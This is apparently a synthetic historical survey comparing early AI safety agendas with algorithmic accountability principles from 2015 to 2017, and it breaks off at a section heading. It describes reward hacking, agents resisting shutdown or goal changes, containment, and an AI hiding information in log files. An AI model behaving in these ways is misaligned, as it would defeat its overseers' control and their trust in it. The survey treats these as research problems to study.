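# Founding Agenda Documents of AI Safety and Algorithmic Accountability, 2015–2017, and What They Left Out

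## The documents, their authors and the terms needed to compare them

AI safety and algorithmic accountability are fields of research on the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) can do. People in AI safety study how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want, and many of them worry most about systems more capable than any that exist. People in algorithmic accountability study software that makes or informs decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job or bail, and ask who must answer for those decisions. Between 2015 and 2017, small groups in both fields published short documents on which problems most needed work. The two fields listed quite different problems, although they were writing partly about the same technology.

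### The seven documents

Three documents concern AI safety. The earliest is the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter whose signatories recommend research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". The letter is based on a longer paper with the same title, here called the priorities paper, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give examples of such research, from labour-market forecasts to the control of very capable machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) narrows the subject to accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of a machine learning system, and describes five research problems.

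On the accountability side, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) sets out five principles and a questionnaire for companies. Thirteen people connected with FAT/ML, a workshop series on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, wrote it. USACM, the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, followed with seven principles in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017).

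The other two documents come from AI Now, a group that became a research institute at New York University. Its first report grew out of a July 2016 meeting that, according to AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium*, brought together 100 experts on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. Boing Boing's *The AI Now Report* (2016) described the report as "25 crisp (if slightly wonky) pages". The second, *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), reviewed new research on labour, bias, civil liberties and governance, and made ten recommendations.

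| Document | Date | Authors and employers | Length | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, with over 8,000 early signatories | Four paragraphs | AI researchers |
| Priorities paper | 2015 in *AI Magazine*, online 2016 | Stuart Russell (UC Berkeley), Daniel Dewey (Oxford), Max Tegmark (MIT) | 10 pages | AI researchers, with economists, lawyers and philosophers |
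| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | June 2016 | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Dan Mané (Google Brain), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Paul Christiano (UC Berkeley), John Schulman (OpenAI) | 29 pages | Machine learning researchers |
| FAT/ML Principles | 2016 | Nicholas Diakopoulos (Maryland), Sorelle Friedler (Haverford), Solon Barocas (Microsoft Research), Cong Yu (Google) and nine academics | One web page | Developers and product managers |
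| AI Now 2016 report | September 2016 | AI Now; Kate Crawford (Microsoft Research) and Meredith Whittaker (Google) chaired the symposium | 25 pages | People who produce, use, govern or assess AI |
| ACM statement | 12 January 2017 | ACM US Public Policy Council | Two pages | Policymakers, institutions that use algorithms, developers |
| AI Now 2017 report | 18 October 2017 | Alex Campolo, Madelyn Sanfilippo (New York University), Whittaker, Crawford | About 36 pages | Public agencies, companies, universities |

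The ACM statement does not name its authors, but UnBias' *USACM panel on algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2017), a notice of a later event, identifies Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson University as one of them. ACM's European policy committee also approved the statement, on 25 May 2017, according to the updated version of ACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017).

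The same people recur within each field. Steinhardt and Christiano signed the open letter as graduate students and co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the following year. Barocas co-organised the first FAT/ML workshop, co-wrote its principles and edited the AI Now 2017 report with Andrew Selbst. But nobody in the table wrote for both fields. Different employers do not explain the split, since Google employed three people who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, one who co-wrote the FAT/ML principles and a chair of the AI Now symposium.

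### The technical terms

A *machine learning model* is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Suppose a developer has thousands of driver's licences, each labelled "genuine" or "fraudulent". A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developer can then use the model to sort new licences.

The examples are the *training data*, and the model will reproduce patterns in them that nobody wanted. Campolo and colleagues imagine that a language system trained on internet writing from the 1990s might associate the word "female" with "receptionist". Problems can also arise from a mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in use, which Amodei and colleagues call *distributional shift*. For instance, cleaning strategies a robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory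 floor.

Training also needs an *objective function*, the quantity that a system's designers have it maximise or minimise, such as the number of mislabelled licences. Designers can easily choose a bad one. Russell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a designer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible and gives it a way to empty its container. The robot will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The designer wanted a clean floor but used the amount of dirt collected as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the real goal.

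The vacuum cleaner is an *agent*, meaning a system that perceives an environment and acts in it to reach a goal. A licence classifier, which takes in a file and returns a label, is not an agent. *Reinforcement learning* trains agents by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and comes to favour those that earn more. In one example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot gets a reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward.

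An *automated decision system* is software that makes or informs decisions about people. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) mentions assigning visas and approving credit. A human operator often makes the final decision, but the software may have influenced it, as Diakopoulos points out in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*. He also describes a man in Boston who could not work for a time because a system wrongly classified his driver's licence as fraudulent, an error called a false positive. Designers can tune a classifier to produce fewer false positives, but it will then miss more real frauds. Diakopoulos regards the choice between the two errors as a value judgement, since they harm different people.

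*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when an automated system produces or passes on worse treatment or outcomes for a social group. One example in ACM's press release for the statement, *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), is a job site that sends more listings for well-paid work to men than to women. Deleting race or sex from the data does not necessarily prevent discrimination. Kroll and colleagues note that a credit application may include an address from which one can infer the applicant's race or religion with some confidence. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues describe *algorithmic accountability* as an obligation to report, explain or justify algorithmic decisions and to mitigate the harm they do.

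Most of these terms apply to both fields. A credit-scoring model has training data and an objective function, just as a learning robot does, and its designers can get either wrong.

### What the authors were reacting to

One stimulus for the safety documents was progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers. The Future of Life Institute letter listed successes in speech recognition, image classification and machine translation, and a year later Amodei and colleagues added video games and the board game Go. Russell and colleagues expected more progress because once a technique leaves the laboratory and makes money, even a small improvement in performance is worth a great deal, so investment in research grows.

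The other stimulus was *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. Researchers had considered the worry before. In 2008–09 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. The panel reported "overall skepticism", though its members still wanted more research. Bostrom signed the open letter, and the priorities paper cites his book several times, for instance on the danger that a sophisticated agent might seize control of its own reward signal. *Concrete Problems* was in part a reaction against the way others had discussed the subject since Bostrom. In it, Amodei and colleagues wrote that one can discuss accidents productively without superintelligent agents, and that such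 extreme scenarios can make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

The accountability side followed the US government's lead. In January 2014 President Obama asked his counsellor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of "big data", the collection and analysis of very large sets of records. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2014), which summarises the findings, is mostly about privacy. Only one of its six recommendations deals with discrimination, and it calls for the federal government to build the technical expertise to detect discriminatory effects. Podesta's working group had warned that automated decisions could disadvantage some groups "whether inadvertently or intentionally", and was particularly concerned about housing, employment and credit.

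Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas responded by organising the first FAT/ML workshop, held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited the review's concern about discriminatory decisions and presented the workshop as an answer to its call for research. On the workshop's NeurIPS page, they asked how a classifier could stay accurate while its designers eliminated discriminatory bias, what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be, and whether outsiders could test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy. The organisers thus treated discrimination from the start as a legal and moral problem that computer scientists might also partly solve by computation.

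One participant, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote about the workshop on her blog mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She recalled that when she left her job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else was thinking about them as far as she knew. That probably understates the earlier work, since Diakopoulos credits the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum with recommending explicit standards of care for software almost two decades before he wrote. The workshop added a place for computer scientists, lawyers and policy people to meet. It led to a full conference in February 2018, for which ACM FAccT (2018) expected more than 450 people.

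Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) argued that companies in Silicon Valley and on Wall Street use secret algorithms to judge people and hide abuses behind trade secrecy, and that transparency would be only a first step towards holding them to account. In May 2016 the White House returned to the subject with a report on algorithmic systems and civil rights. The announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *White House Report on Big Data Discrimination* (2016), lists case studies on credit, employment, higher education and criminal justice, and says the report was meant to identify problems and prompt discussion, not to offer remedies. EPIC's *White House Report Points to Risks with Big Data* (2016) quotes the report's remark that algorithmic systems depend on "imperfect inputs, logic, probability, and people". Within a year the FAT/ML group and ACM had both published proposals for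 remedies.

### Six questions for comparing them

The documents differ in length, purpose and vocabulary, so comparing them topic by topic would mostly show that they use different words. Six questions make the comparison fairer:

1. What kind of system do the authors picture?
2. What harm do they fear?
3. What do they think causes it?
4. Over what time do they expect it?
5. Who do they think must act?
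6. What remedy do they propose?

The Boston licence and the broken vase illustrate the questions. In the Boston case, the system is a classifier, the cause is a false positive, and the harm, a man's loss of work, has already happened. Diakopoulos wants the organisations that run such systems to let people inspect, dispute and correct wrong labels. In the vase case, the system is an agent, the harm is damage to its surroundings, and the cause is a reward that leaves out something the designer cares about. Amodei and colleagues think researchers can experiment on this problem now, but expect it to matter more as agents become more capable and autonomous. They want machine learning researchers to act, and one remedy they discuss is penalising the agent for changing its environment more than the task requires.

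Five of the six answers clearly differ. The third is less clear-cut, because both harms stem from a choice designers made, in one case about which errors to tolerate and in the other about what to reward. Much of the later argument over whether discrimination is a kind of accident depends on how much weight to give that resemblance.

### Stated exclusions and silent omissions

A *stated exclusion* is a problem that authors name and say they will not cover. Amodei and colleagues, for example, "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but set out to discuss another class of problem. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues deliberately omitted privacy and the impact of human experimentation from their list because they thought others had covered both well, but they encouraged readers to consider them anyway. A single quotation is enough to establish a stated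 exclusion, but the exclusion does not show that the authors thought the problem unimportant.

A *silent omission* is a relevant problem that a document never mentions. No quotation can establish one, so somebody has to search the full text, and searching for particular words can easily mislead. The words "discrimination", "fairness" and "bias" appear nowhere in the body of the priorities paper, but in a passage on automation and income, Russell and colleagues write that the resulting disparity may fall "along lines of race, class, and gender". They recognized unequal effects on social groups, though they did not discuss biased decision systems. Similarly, the phrase "distributional shift" is absent from the ACM statement, but USACM describes much the same problem when it warns that systems can go wrong if the conditions of their use change and invalidate the original assumptions.

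Searches can also turn up words used in a different sense. When Diakopoulos writes that ranking is by definition "about discrimination", he means that any ranking puts some things ahead of others. Campolo and colleagues point out that "bias" has a formal statistical sense as well as legal and moral ones.

Even after a careful search, one must still judge whether a missing topic was relevant. A paper about cleaning robots does not mention tax law, and nobody would call that an omission. The absence of discriminatory decision systems from the priorities paper is harder to dismiss, because the White House had named the problem eight months before the open letter appeared, and the paper covers law, privacy and inequality, where one would expect to find it. However, Russell and colleagues warn at the outset that their examples are not exhaustive, which weakens any inference from what is missing.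 Length also matters, because a two-page statement has to leave out nearly everything. A gap in the ACM principles is therefore weaker evidence of what their authors considered out of scope than a gap in a 36-page report.

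## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities paper

The open letter and the priorities paper came out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology, organised the conference. Its staff wanted people who build AI systems to meet economists, lawyers and ethicists and identify promising research directions. No journalists attended, and under the Chatham House Rule participants needed permission to repeat what anyone else had said.

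Eleven people planned the meeting, among them Russell, Tegmark, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind and senior researchers at Google and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists four half-day sessions. Economists discussed how to gain from AI without damaging the labour market, and AI researchers discussed how and when anyone might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Elon Musk and others spoke on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The last session covered the law on autonomous systems, including liability and the rules for military and financial systems.

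Half of the conference programme was about machines that did not yet exist, and no session was about biased decisions on loans, jobs or bail. The Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, *The Future of AI* (2015), includes a law professor who specialised in robotics, several economists and a manager from Google's public policy team. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas had held the first FAT/ML workshop three weeks earlier, but neither is named in the conference photograph.

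### The letter, its date and its signatories

The letter's page on the Future of Life Institute's website is dated 28 October 2015, more than nine months after the letter came out. According to a participant's note on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, the letter circulated at the January conference. It was public by 11 January, when Galef (2015) announced it for the Future of Life Institute in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge reprinted it in full in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The Future of Life Institute's page about the conference also has an October date, so these dates probably record when staff posted the pages.

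The open letter is short and mild. The signatories say that AI research is progressing steadily and that the benefits could be huge, perhaps even the end of disease and poverty. They add that the field has so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and recommend more research on making capable systems robust and beneficial. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or any other particular danger. It describes what might go wrong only as "pitfalls", and refers readers to the attached priorities document for examples of research.

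That made the letter easy to sign. People who thought superintelligence impossible and people who thought it imminent could both agree with every sentence. Russell and colleagues later described the signatures as being "in support of the research priorities outlined here", which is probably an overstatement. A signature shows that a person wanted more research of this general kind, but it is weak evidence that they supported any single item in the longer document.

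CSER counted just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories on 11 January. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), printed the letter that winter. The institute's page now shows 11,251 signatures. The magazine's editor noted that the signatories included filmmakers, artists and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists.

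The early signatories, however, came mostly from mainstream AI research. *AI Magazine* printed the names in the order they were signed. Russell is first, followed by Tom Dietterich, who was president of AAAI at the time. The founders of DeepMind are close behind, as are Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much to develop deep learning. Musk is 37th and the physicist Stephen Hawking 46th. The list also includes people who had worked for years on the dangers of superintelligence, such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

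### How the press and other researchers reacted

Newspapers and websites led with Musk and Hawking. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, since the letter contains no pledge and its signatories asked for more research. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity* (2015) came with a picture of the Terminator. Statt's (2015) story for the technology site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, began with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he wrote that such a machine was decades away.

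Some coverage was closer to the letter's text. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), a report on the science site Phys.org, described a call for attention to safety and ethics "to prevent dangers to society". *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), from the University of Washington, presented the letter through two of the university's signatories, law professor Ryan Calo and computer scientist Daniel Weld.

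The alarming stories had some basis in the concerns of the people behind the letter, but not in its wording. The Future of Life Institute worried about human extinction, Hawking had recently warned that AI could "supersede" people, and a quarter of the conference programme was about an intelligence explosion.

In the conclusion to the journal version of the priorities paper, Russell and colleagues report that others, whom they don't name, have called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", a description they "vigorously contest". They reply that AI's growing capabilities obviously mean a growing effect on society, and that AI researchers have a duty to make that effect a good one. The passage is missing from their version of 23 January 2015, so they added it some time after the first wave of publicity.

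The charge does not fit the documents well. People who ran some of the world's leading AI laboratories had signed the letter, and it contained no proposal to slow AI down. But a critic might have worried instead that talk of dangerous machines would turn the public against the field, whatever the signatories wrote. The paper's reply does not address that worry, and the headlines provided some evidence for it.

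### Short-term priorities: the economy, law and ethics

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the priorities paper with help from János Kramár and Richard Mallah of the institute, and took comments from many others, including people who had been in Puerto Rico. They divide the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term part covers the economy, then law and ethics, then computer science.

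The economic questions are mostly about work, including which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to the wages of less skilled workers and creative workers. Russell and colleagues want research on responses such as retraining, tax changes and a basic income. They also point out that unemployment is not the same as leisure. Some groups have lived well without needing to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of present-day Qatar, and the paper calls for research into what made that possible. It also calls for work on economic measures, because gross domestic product may be a poor guide to how well people live in a heavily automated economy.

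The main legal example is the self-driving car. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on US roads, Russell and colleagues write, their makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The families of those who died would know whom to sue, but the people saved would be unaware that the cars had saved them. They ask what legal framework would let society keep the safety benefit, and whether governments need a specialist body such as the Federal Robotics Commission that Calo had proposed.

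Russell and colleagues ask more questions about autonomous weapons than about any other topic. They ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them and then enforce the ban. If armies do use these weapons, the paper asks how commanders can keep a particular person responsible for each attack. It also asks whether the weapons would make governments more willing to fight, or could start wars by accident.

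The much shorter item on privacy concerns how the right to privacy should apply when AI systems can interpret surveillance footage, telephone calls and emails. Two further items cover the ethics of machines that must weigh injury against expense, and the role of computer scientists in making law and policy. Russell and colleagues leave all of these as questions for others to study and, unlike the FAT/ML group and USACM, propose no rules for companies or governments.

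### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science part is more systematic. Russell and colleagues sort the ways in which an AI system can fail into four areas of research:

- *Verification*: how to show by proof that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- *Validity*: how to avoid unwanted behaviour from a system that does meet them. ("Did I build the right system?")
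- *Security*: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- *Control*: how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Engineers can already verify some ordinary software. One example in the paper is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code researchers mathematically proved to match its formal specification. Such a proof assumes a fixed and fully known machine, but a robot works in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. One way around this is to prove the weaker claim that the robot acts correctly given what it knows.

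Learning makes verification even harder, because the designer does not write the final behaviour. Statistical learning theory can guarantee that a learned program's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but mostly under conditions that Russell and colleagues call "somewhat unrealistic", such as every example being an independent draw from one unchanging source. Distributional shift violates that condition. Even where the conditions hold, a useful guarantee can require an impractical number of examples.

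Suppose the proof succeeds anyway. It will have this form:

> If the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

Russell and colleagues identify two ways a system with such a proof can still turn out badly. The assumptions φ may be false, so that the system breaks the requirements ψ, or the system may satisfy ψ but behave in a way nobody wants.

To see the difference, suppose the robot vacuum cleaner's designer proves that on a dry floor (φ) it will pick up every small object it can reach (ψ). If someone spills water and the motor fails, the assumption is false, and the robot breaks the requirement by leaving objects on the floor.

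Suppose the designer also assumed that every small object on the floor is rubbish. If somebody drops an earring, the robot picks it up and crushes it. The robot has satisfied ψ, and the result is bad only because the assumption was false.

In Russell and colleagues' textbook example, a robot is required to collect as much dirt as it can, and the requirement itself is the mistake. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, a robot that cleans it once collects 100 grams, while a robot that keeps dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again collects a kilogram in ten rounds. The floor is no cleaner than it was after the first round. Proving that the program maximises the dirt collected would not help, because this behaviour is what the requirement calls for.

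The designer can fix this by scoring the robot on how little dirt is left on the floor instead of how much it collects. Dumping 100 grams then makes the score worse, so the robot has no reason to do it. This fix is simple for a vacuum cleaner, but Russell and colleagues note that in software engineering a correct specification is often harder to write than correct code. No one can prove that a specification is right, because a proof would need a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare with ψ, and none exists.

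Security matters partly because verification has limits. A proof that software resists attack depends on its assumptions too, and attackers look for cases where those assumptions are false. Russell and colleagues expect AI systems to become targets of cyberattacks and tools for carrying them out, but also to help detect intrusions and find flaws in code. In the short term, control mainly concerns vehicles and weapons. A car that drives itself most of the time must at some point hand over to a human driver, and engineers need to work out when and how.

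### What the long-term part adds

The long-term priorities concern systems that could learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that the probability of someone building such a system is not negligible, so a modest investment in research is sensible, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They do not predict when, or whether, it will happen.

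The paper cites two famous mistakes as evidence. Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Britain's Astronomer Royal called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before the first satellite. These cases show that experts can be far too sceptical about a technology, but not that they usually are, and one could easily list inventions that never arrived. The examples are probably still enough to support the paper's argument, which is only that the probability shouldn't be treated as zero.

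The same four headings appear again, with new problems under each. Verification must now cover systems that modify themselves. A program might, for example, rewrite itself only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version also relies on proofs, the old one must first establish that those proofs are trustworthy. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. For related reasons, such a system cannot, in any obvious way, prove that another system as strong as itself is trustworthy. Russell and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether researchers can get round this.

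The main addition under validity is *value learning*. A designer can define a clean floor but can't write down everything that matters to people. Russell and colleagues ask the reader to imagine translating an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Even a literal translation is far beyond present abilities, and it would work badly because legislators expect judges to apply the law flexibly and with background knowledge that a machine may lack.

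The alternative is for the system to learn values from people. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the system observes how a person acts and works out what reward would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and the agent works out how to act. The inverse method assumes that the person is rational or nearly so, and people often are not. Russell and colleagues therefore mention other approaches that start from different models of how people think.

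The paper adds *containment* to the problems of security. If validity and control remain unsolved, researchers may want to run a powerful system in a closed environment where it can do little damage. Security engineers normally defend a system against outsiders, but here they would also have to defend the outside world against the system. Containment may be too hard to solve in general, so the authors suggest designing each system and its container together.

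A capable agent is harder to control because it may have a reason to resist. A machine that chooses whatever actions best complete its task will tend to avoid shutdown, since it cannot complete the task once it is off. It will tend to resist changes to its goal for the same reason. This behavior requires only a task and enough ability to foresee what would interrupt it, not hostility or a survival instinct. A *corrigible* system does not resist in this way, and Russell and colleagues think it may be possible to design goals or decision procedures with that property.

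Acquiring resources is another step that helps with almost any task, so "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also recommends research on "domestic" goals, which are limited in scope. Unlike most of the paper's long-term part, this discussion proposes experiments, in which researchers could look for such behaviour in simple systems and study when it arises.

### Where the agenda stopped

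The paper covers topics from the minimum wage to Gödel's theorem, which makes its omissions more noticeable. The strings "discriminat", "bias" and "accountability" do not appear anywhere in the full text, and "fair" appears only inside "affairs". "Transparency" appears once, in a question about autonomous weapons.

The paper's only remark about race, class and gender is in its item on labour-market forecasting, where unequal harm comes from machines taking over some people's jobs and not others'. No item covers the different kind of harm done by a biased hiring program, which helps decide who gets a job that still exists.

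Some items come close to addressing how organisations use predictions about people. Russell and colleagues note that AI could disrupt finance, insurance and many consumer markets by learning to predict behaviour. Lenders and insurers use such predictions to decide whom to accept and what to charge, and the White House review had feared discrimination in these decisions. The paper, however, discusses only the disruption to markets. The item on privacy likewise covers what machines may learn about people, but not how organisations then treat them based on the results.

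Russell and colleagues revised the text in several places between January and December 2015, but still left out discrimination. They added a question about whether autonomous weapons would become the tool of choice for "oppressors or terrorists", and changed a reference to predicting "agent actions" in markets to "human and market behaviors".

The institute also produced a much longer companion, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, for people thinking of applying for its grants. Musk had given the institute $10 million to fund those grants, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The survey runs to 27 pages before its references. Its questions include whether a confined AI could hide information in its log files with invisible characters, and who should decide which human values a machine adopts. It mentions "fairness" once,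 in a list of ethical values with compassion, generosity and mercy, and never mentions discriminatory decisions. Lack of space cannot explain that omission, although the contributors warned that some important questions were surely missing.

The choice of social topics more likely followed the expertise of the people involved. Erik Brynjolfsson and Michael Osborne, who both commented on the draft, are cited for their work on automation and jobs. Calo and Heather Roff also commented, and the paper cites Calo on the law of robotics and Roff on autonomous weapons. David Vladeck, cited on liability, spoke at the conference. No one the paper thanks by name had organised the FAT/ML workshop or written its call for papers. This explanation fits the evidence better than a decision to exclude the subject, of which there is no trace in any version, but it doesn't prove that involving different people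 would have produced a different agenda.

Unfair discrimination by algorithms would have fit within the paper's four technical categories. A lender could prove that a credit model meets its accuracy target and still find that it unfairly turns down members of one group. That is a failure of validity, roughly as the paper defines it. But the paper's examples of validity are about agents such as a vacuum cleaner, so readers would have had to make the connection to lending themselves.

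## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and its definition of an accident

Unwanted behavior by AI systems was one topic among many in the priorities paper, but it was the whole subject of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues released on 21 June 2016. *Concrete Problems* presents five problems, chosen so that machine learning researchers could start experimenting on them straight away. It reviews earlier work on each problem and suggests first experiments. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's share of the work.

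### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues define an accident twice, in slightly different words. In the introduction, they define accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people "specify the wrong objective function, are not careful about the learning process", or make other mistakes in implementing machine learning. A page later, they describe an accident as a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced "harmful and unexpected results".

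Both versions compare what the system did with what its designer intended. If a criminal builds a program to break into websites and it works, the harm is not an accident by this definition. The definition also does not address whether the designer's goal was good or whether the people affected would have agreed to it.

"Unintended" and "unexpected" are not quite the same. A company that tests an unfinished self-driving car on public roads does not intend to hit anyone, but its engineers may well expect some crashes. A crash would be an accident under the "unintended" wording but arguably not under the "unexpected" one. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not discuss the difference, and critics later raised this kind of case.

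The paper then sorts accidents by the point in the design process where something went wrong:

1. *The objective function is wrong.* Harm would follow even if the system learned perfectly from unlimited data. Side effects and reward hacking belong here.
2. *The objective is right but too expensive to check often.* The designer could, for example, ask a person to judge each action, but can't afford to, so the system has to extrapolate from a few judgements. The authors call the problem of coping with this *scalable oversight*.
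3. *The objective is right, but the system has learned too little.* It acts on scarce or badly chosen data, or its model is too simple. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong here.

Conn (2016) published a conversation about the paper in *Transcript* between Amodei and Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Amodei told Baum he found it useful to start from these three categories before turning to the five problems.

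The categories overlap in practice. When the real objective is impractical to check, a designer will train the system on one that is easier to check, and this substitute is then a wrong objective. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Greg Brockman describe the gap between the real objective and the substitute as "an important source of accident risk".

Amodei and his co-authors expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning improved, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as people gave systems more autonomy. They thought systems that only make recommendations can usually do only limited harm.

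### Side effects

The paper's running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot. Its designer could penalise it for breaking a vase in its way, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalising change in general. They expect side effects to be bad on average because the present state of a room probably reflects what people want.

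The simplest penalty is d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the present state of the room, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty of this kind from the reward for the task:

> total reward = task reward − β × d

The number β determines how heavily change counts. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point per step. Let d be the number of objects that have changed by the end, including the box, and let β be 3.

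| What the robot does | Task reward | Objects changed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks through the vase (4 steps) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Walks around the vase (6 steps) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the robot would break the vase, because 6 points is more than 4. The penalty makes it walk around the vase instead, but the designer has to choose β carefully. If β is below 2, the robot still breaks the vase, and if β is above 4, it does best by never moving the box.

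A worse problem is that d is the same whoever caused the change. If an office worker eats her sandwich, one more object has changed and the robot loses 3 points. The robot scores higher if it can stop her by taking one or two steps to stand in her way. An agent with this penalty will resist all change, including natural changes and those made by other people.

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind produced this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent had to reach a goal square, which it could do equally fast with or without disturbing the dish. An agent with no penalty left the sushi alone, but agents penalised for departing from the starting state knocked the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

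A better method is to compare the room with the state it would be in if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. Amodei and colleagues write this policy as π_null. The robot is not penalized when the worker eats her sandwich, because she would have eaten it anyway. It is still penalized for walking into the vase and breaking it, since the vase would otherwise have stayed intact.

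It is not always clear what "passive" means, though. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan could count as unchanging or as constantly changing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that designers could instead start from a policy they know to be safe, even if it performs badly, and look for improvements.

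The passive comparison can also lead a robot to undo its good work. In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. If it had done nothing, the vase would have reached the end of the belt and broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) had already described this problem with the example of a system that builds a house and then keeps the owner out, because living there for years would change the owner's life and the local economy.

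Krakovna's group avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, then projecting both outcomes forward to catch delayed damage. They added a measure of how many other states the agent could still reach. The combination worked in their small simulations, but they did not consider it a complete solution.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalising a robot for merely being in a position to do damage, for example by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. It examines an existing measure of influence, *empowerment*, but this measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much it can change them. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only one bit of empowerment. A robot penalised for empowerment might even smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

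"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledges that avoiding side effects is a proxy for the real goal, which is that agents not harm other people's interests. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. This standard is broader than the paper's definition of an accident, which mentions only what the designer had in mind.

### Reward hacking, oversight and exploration

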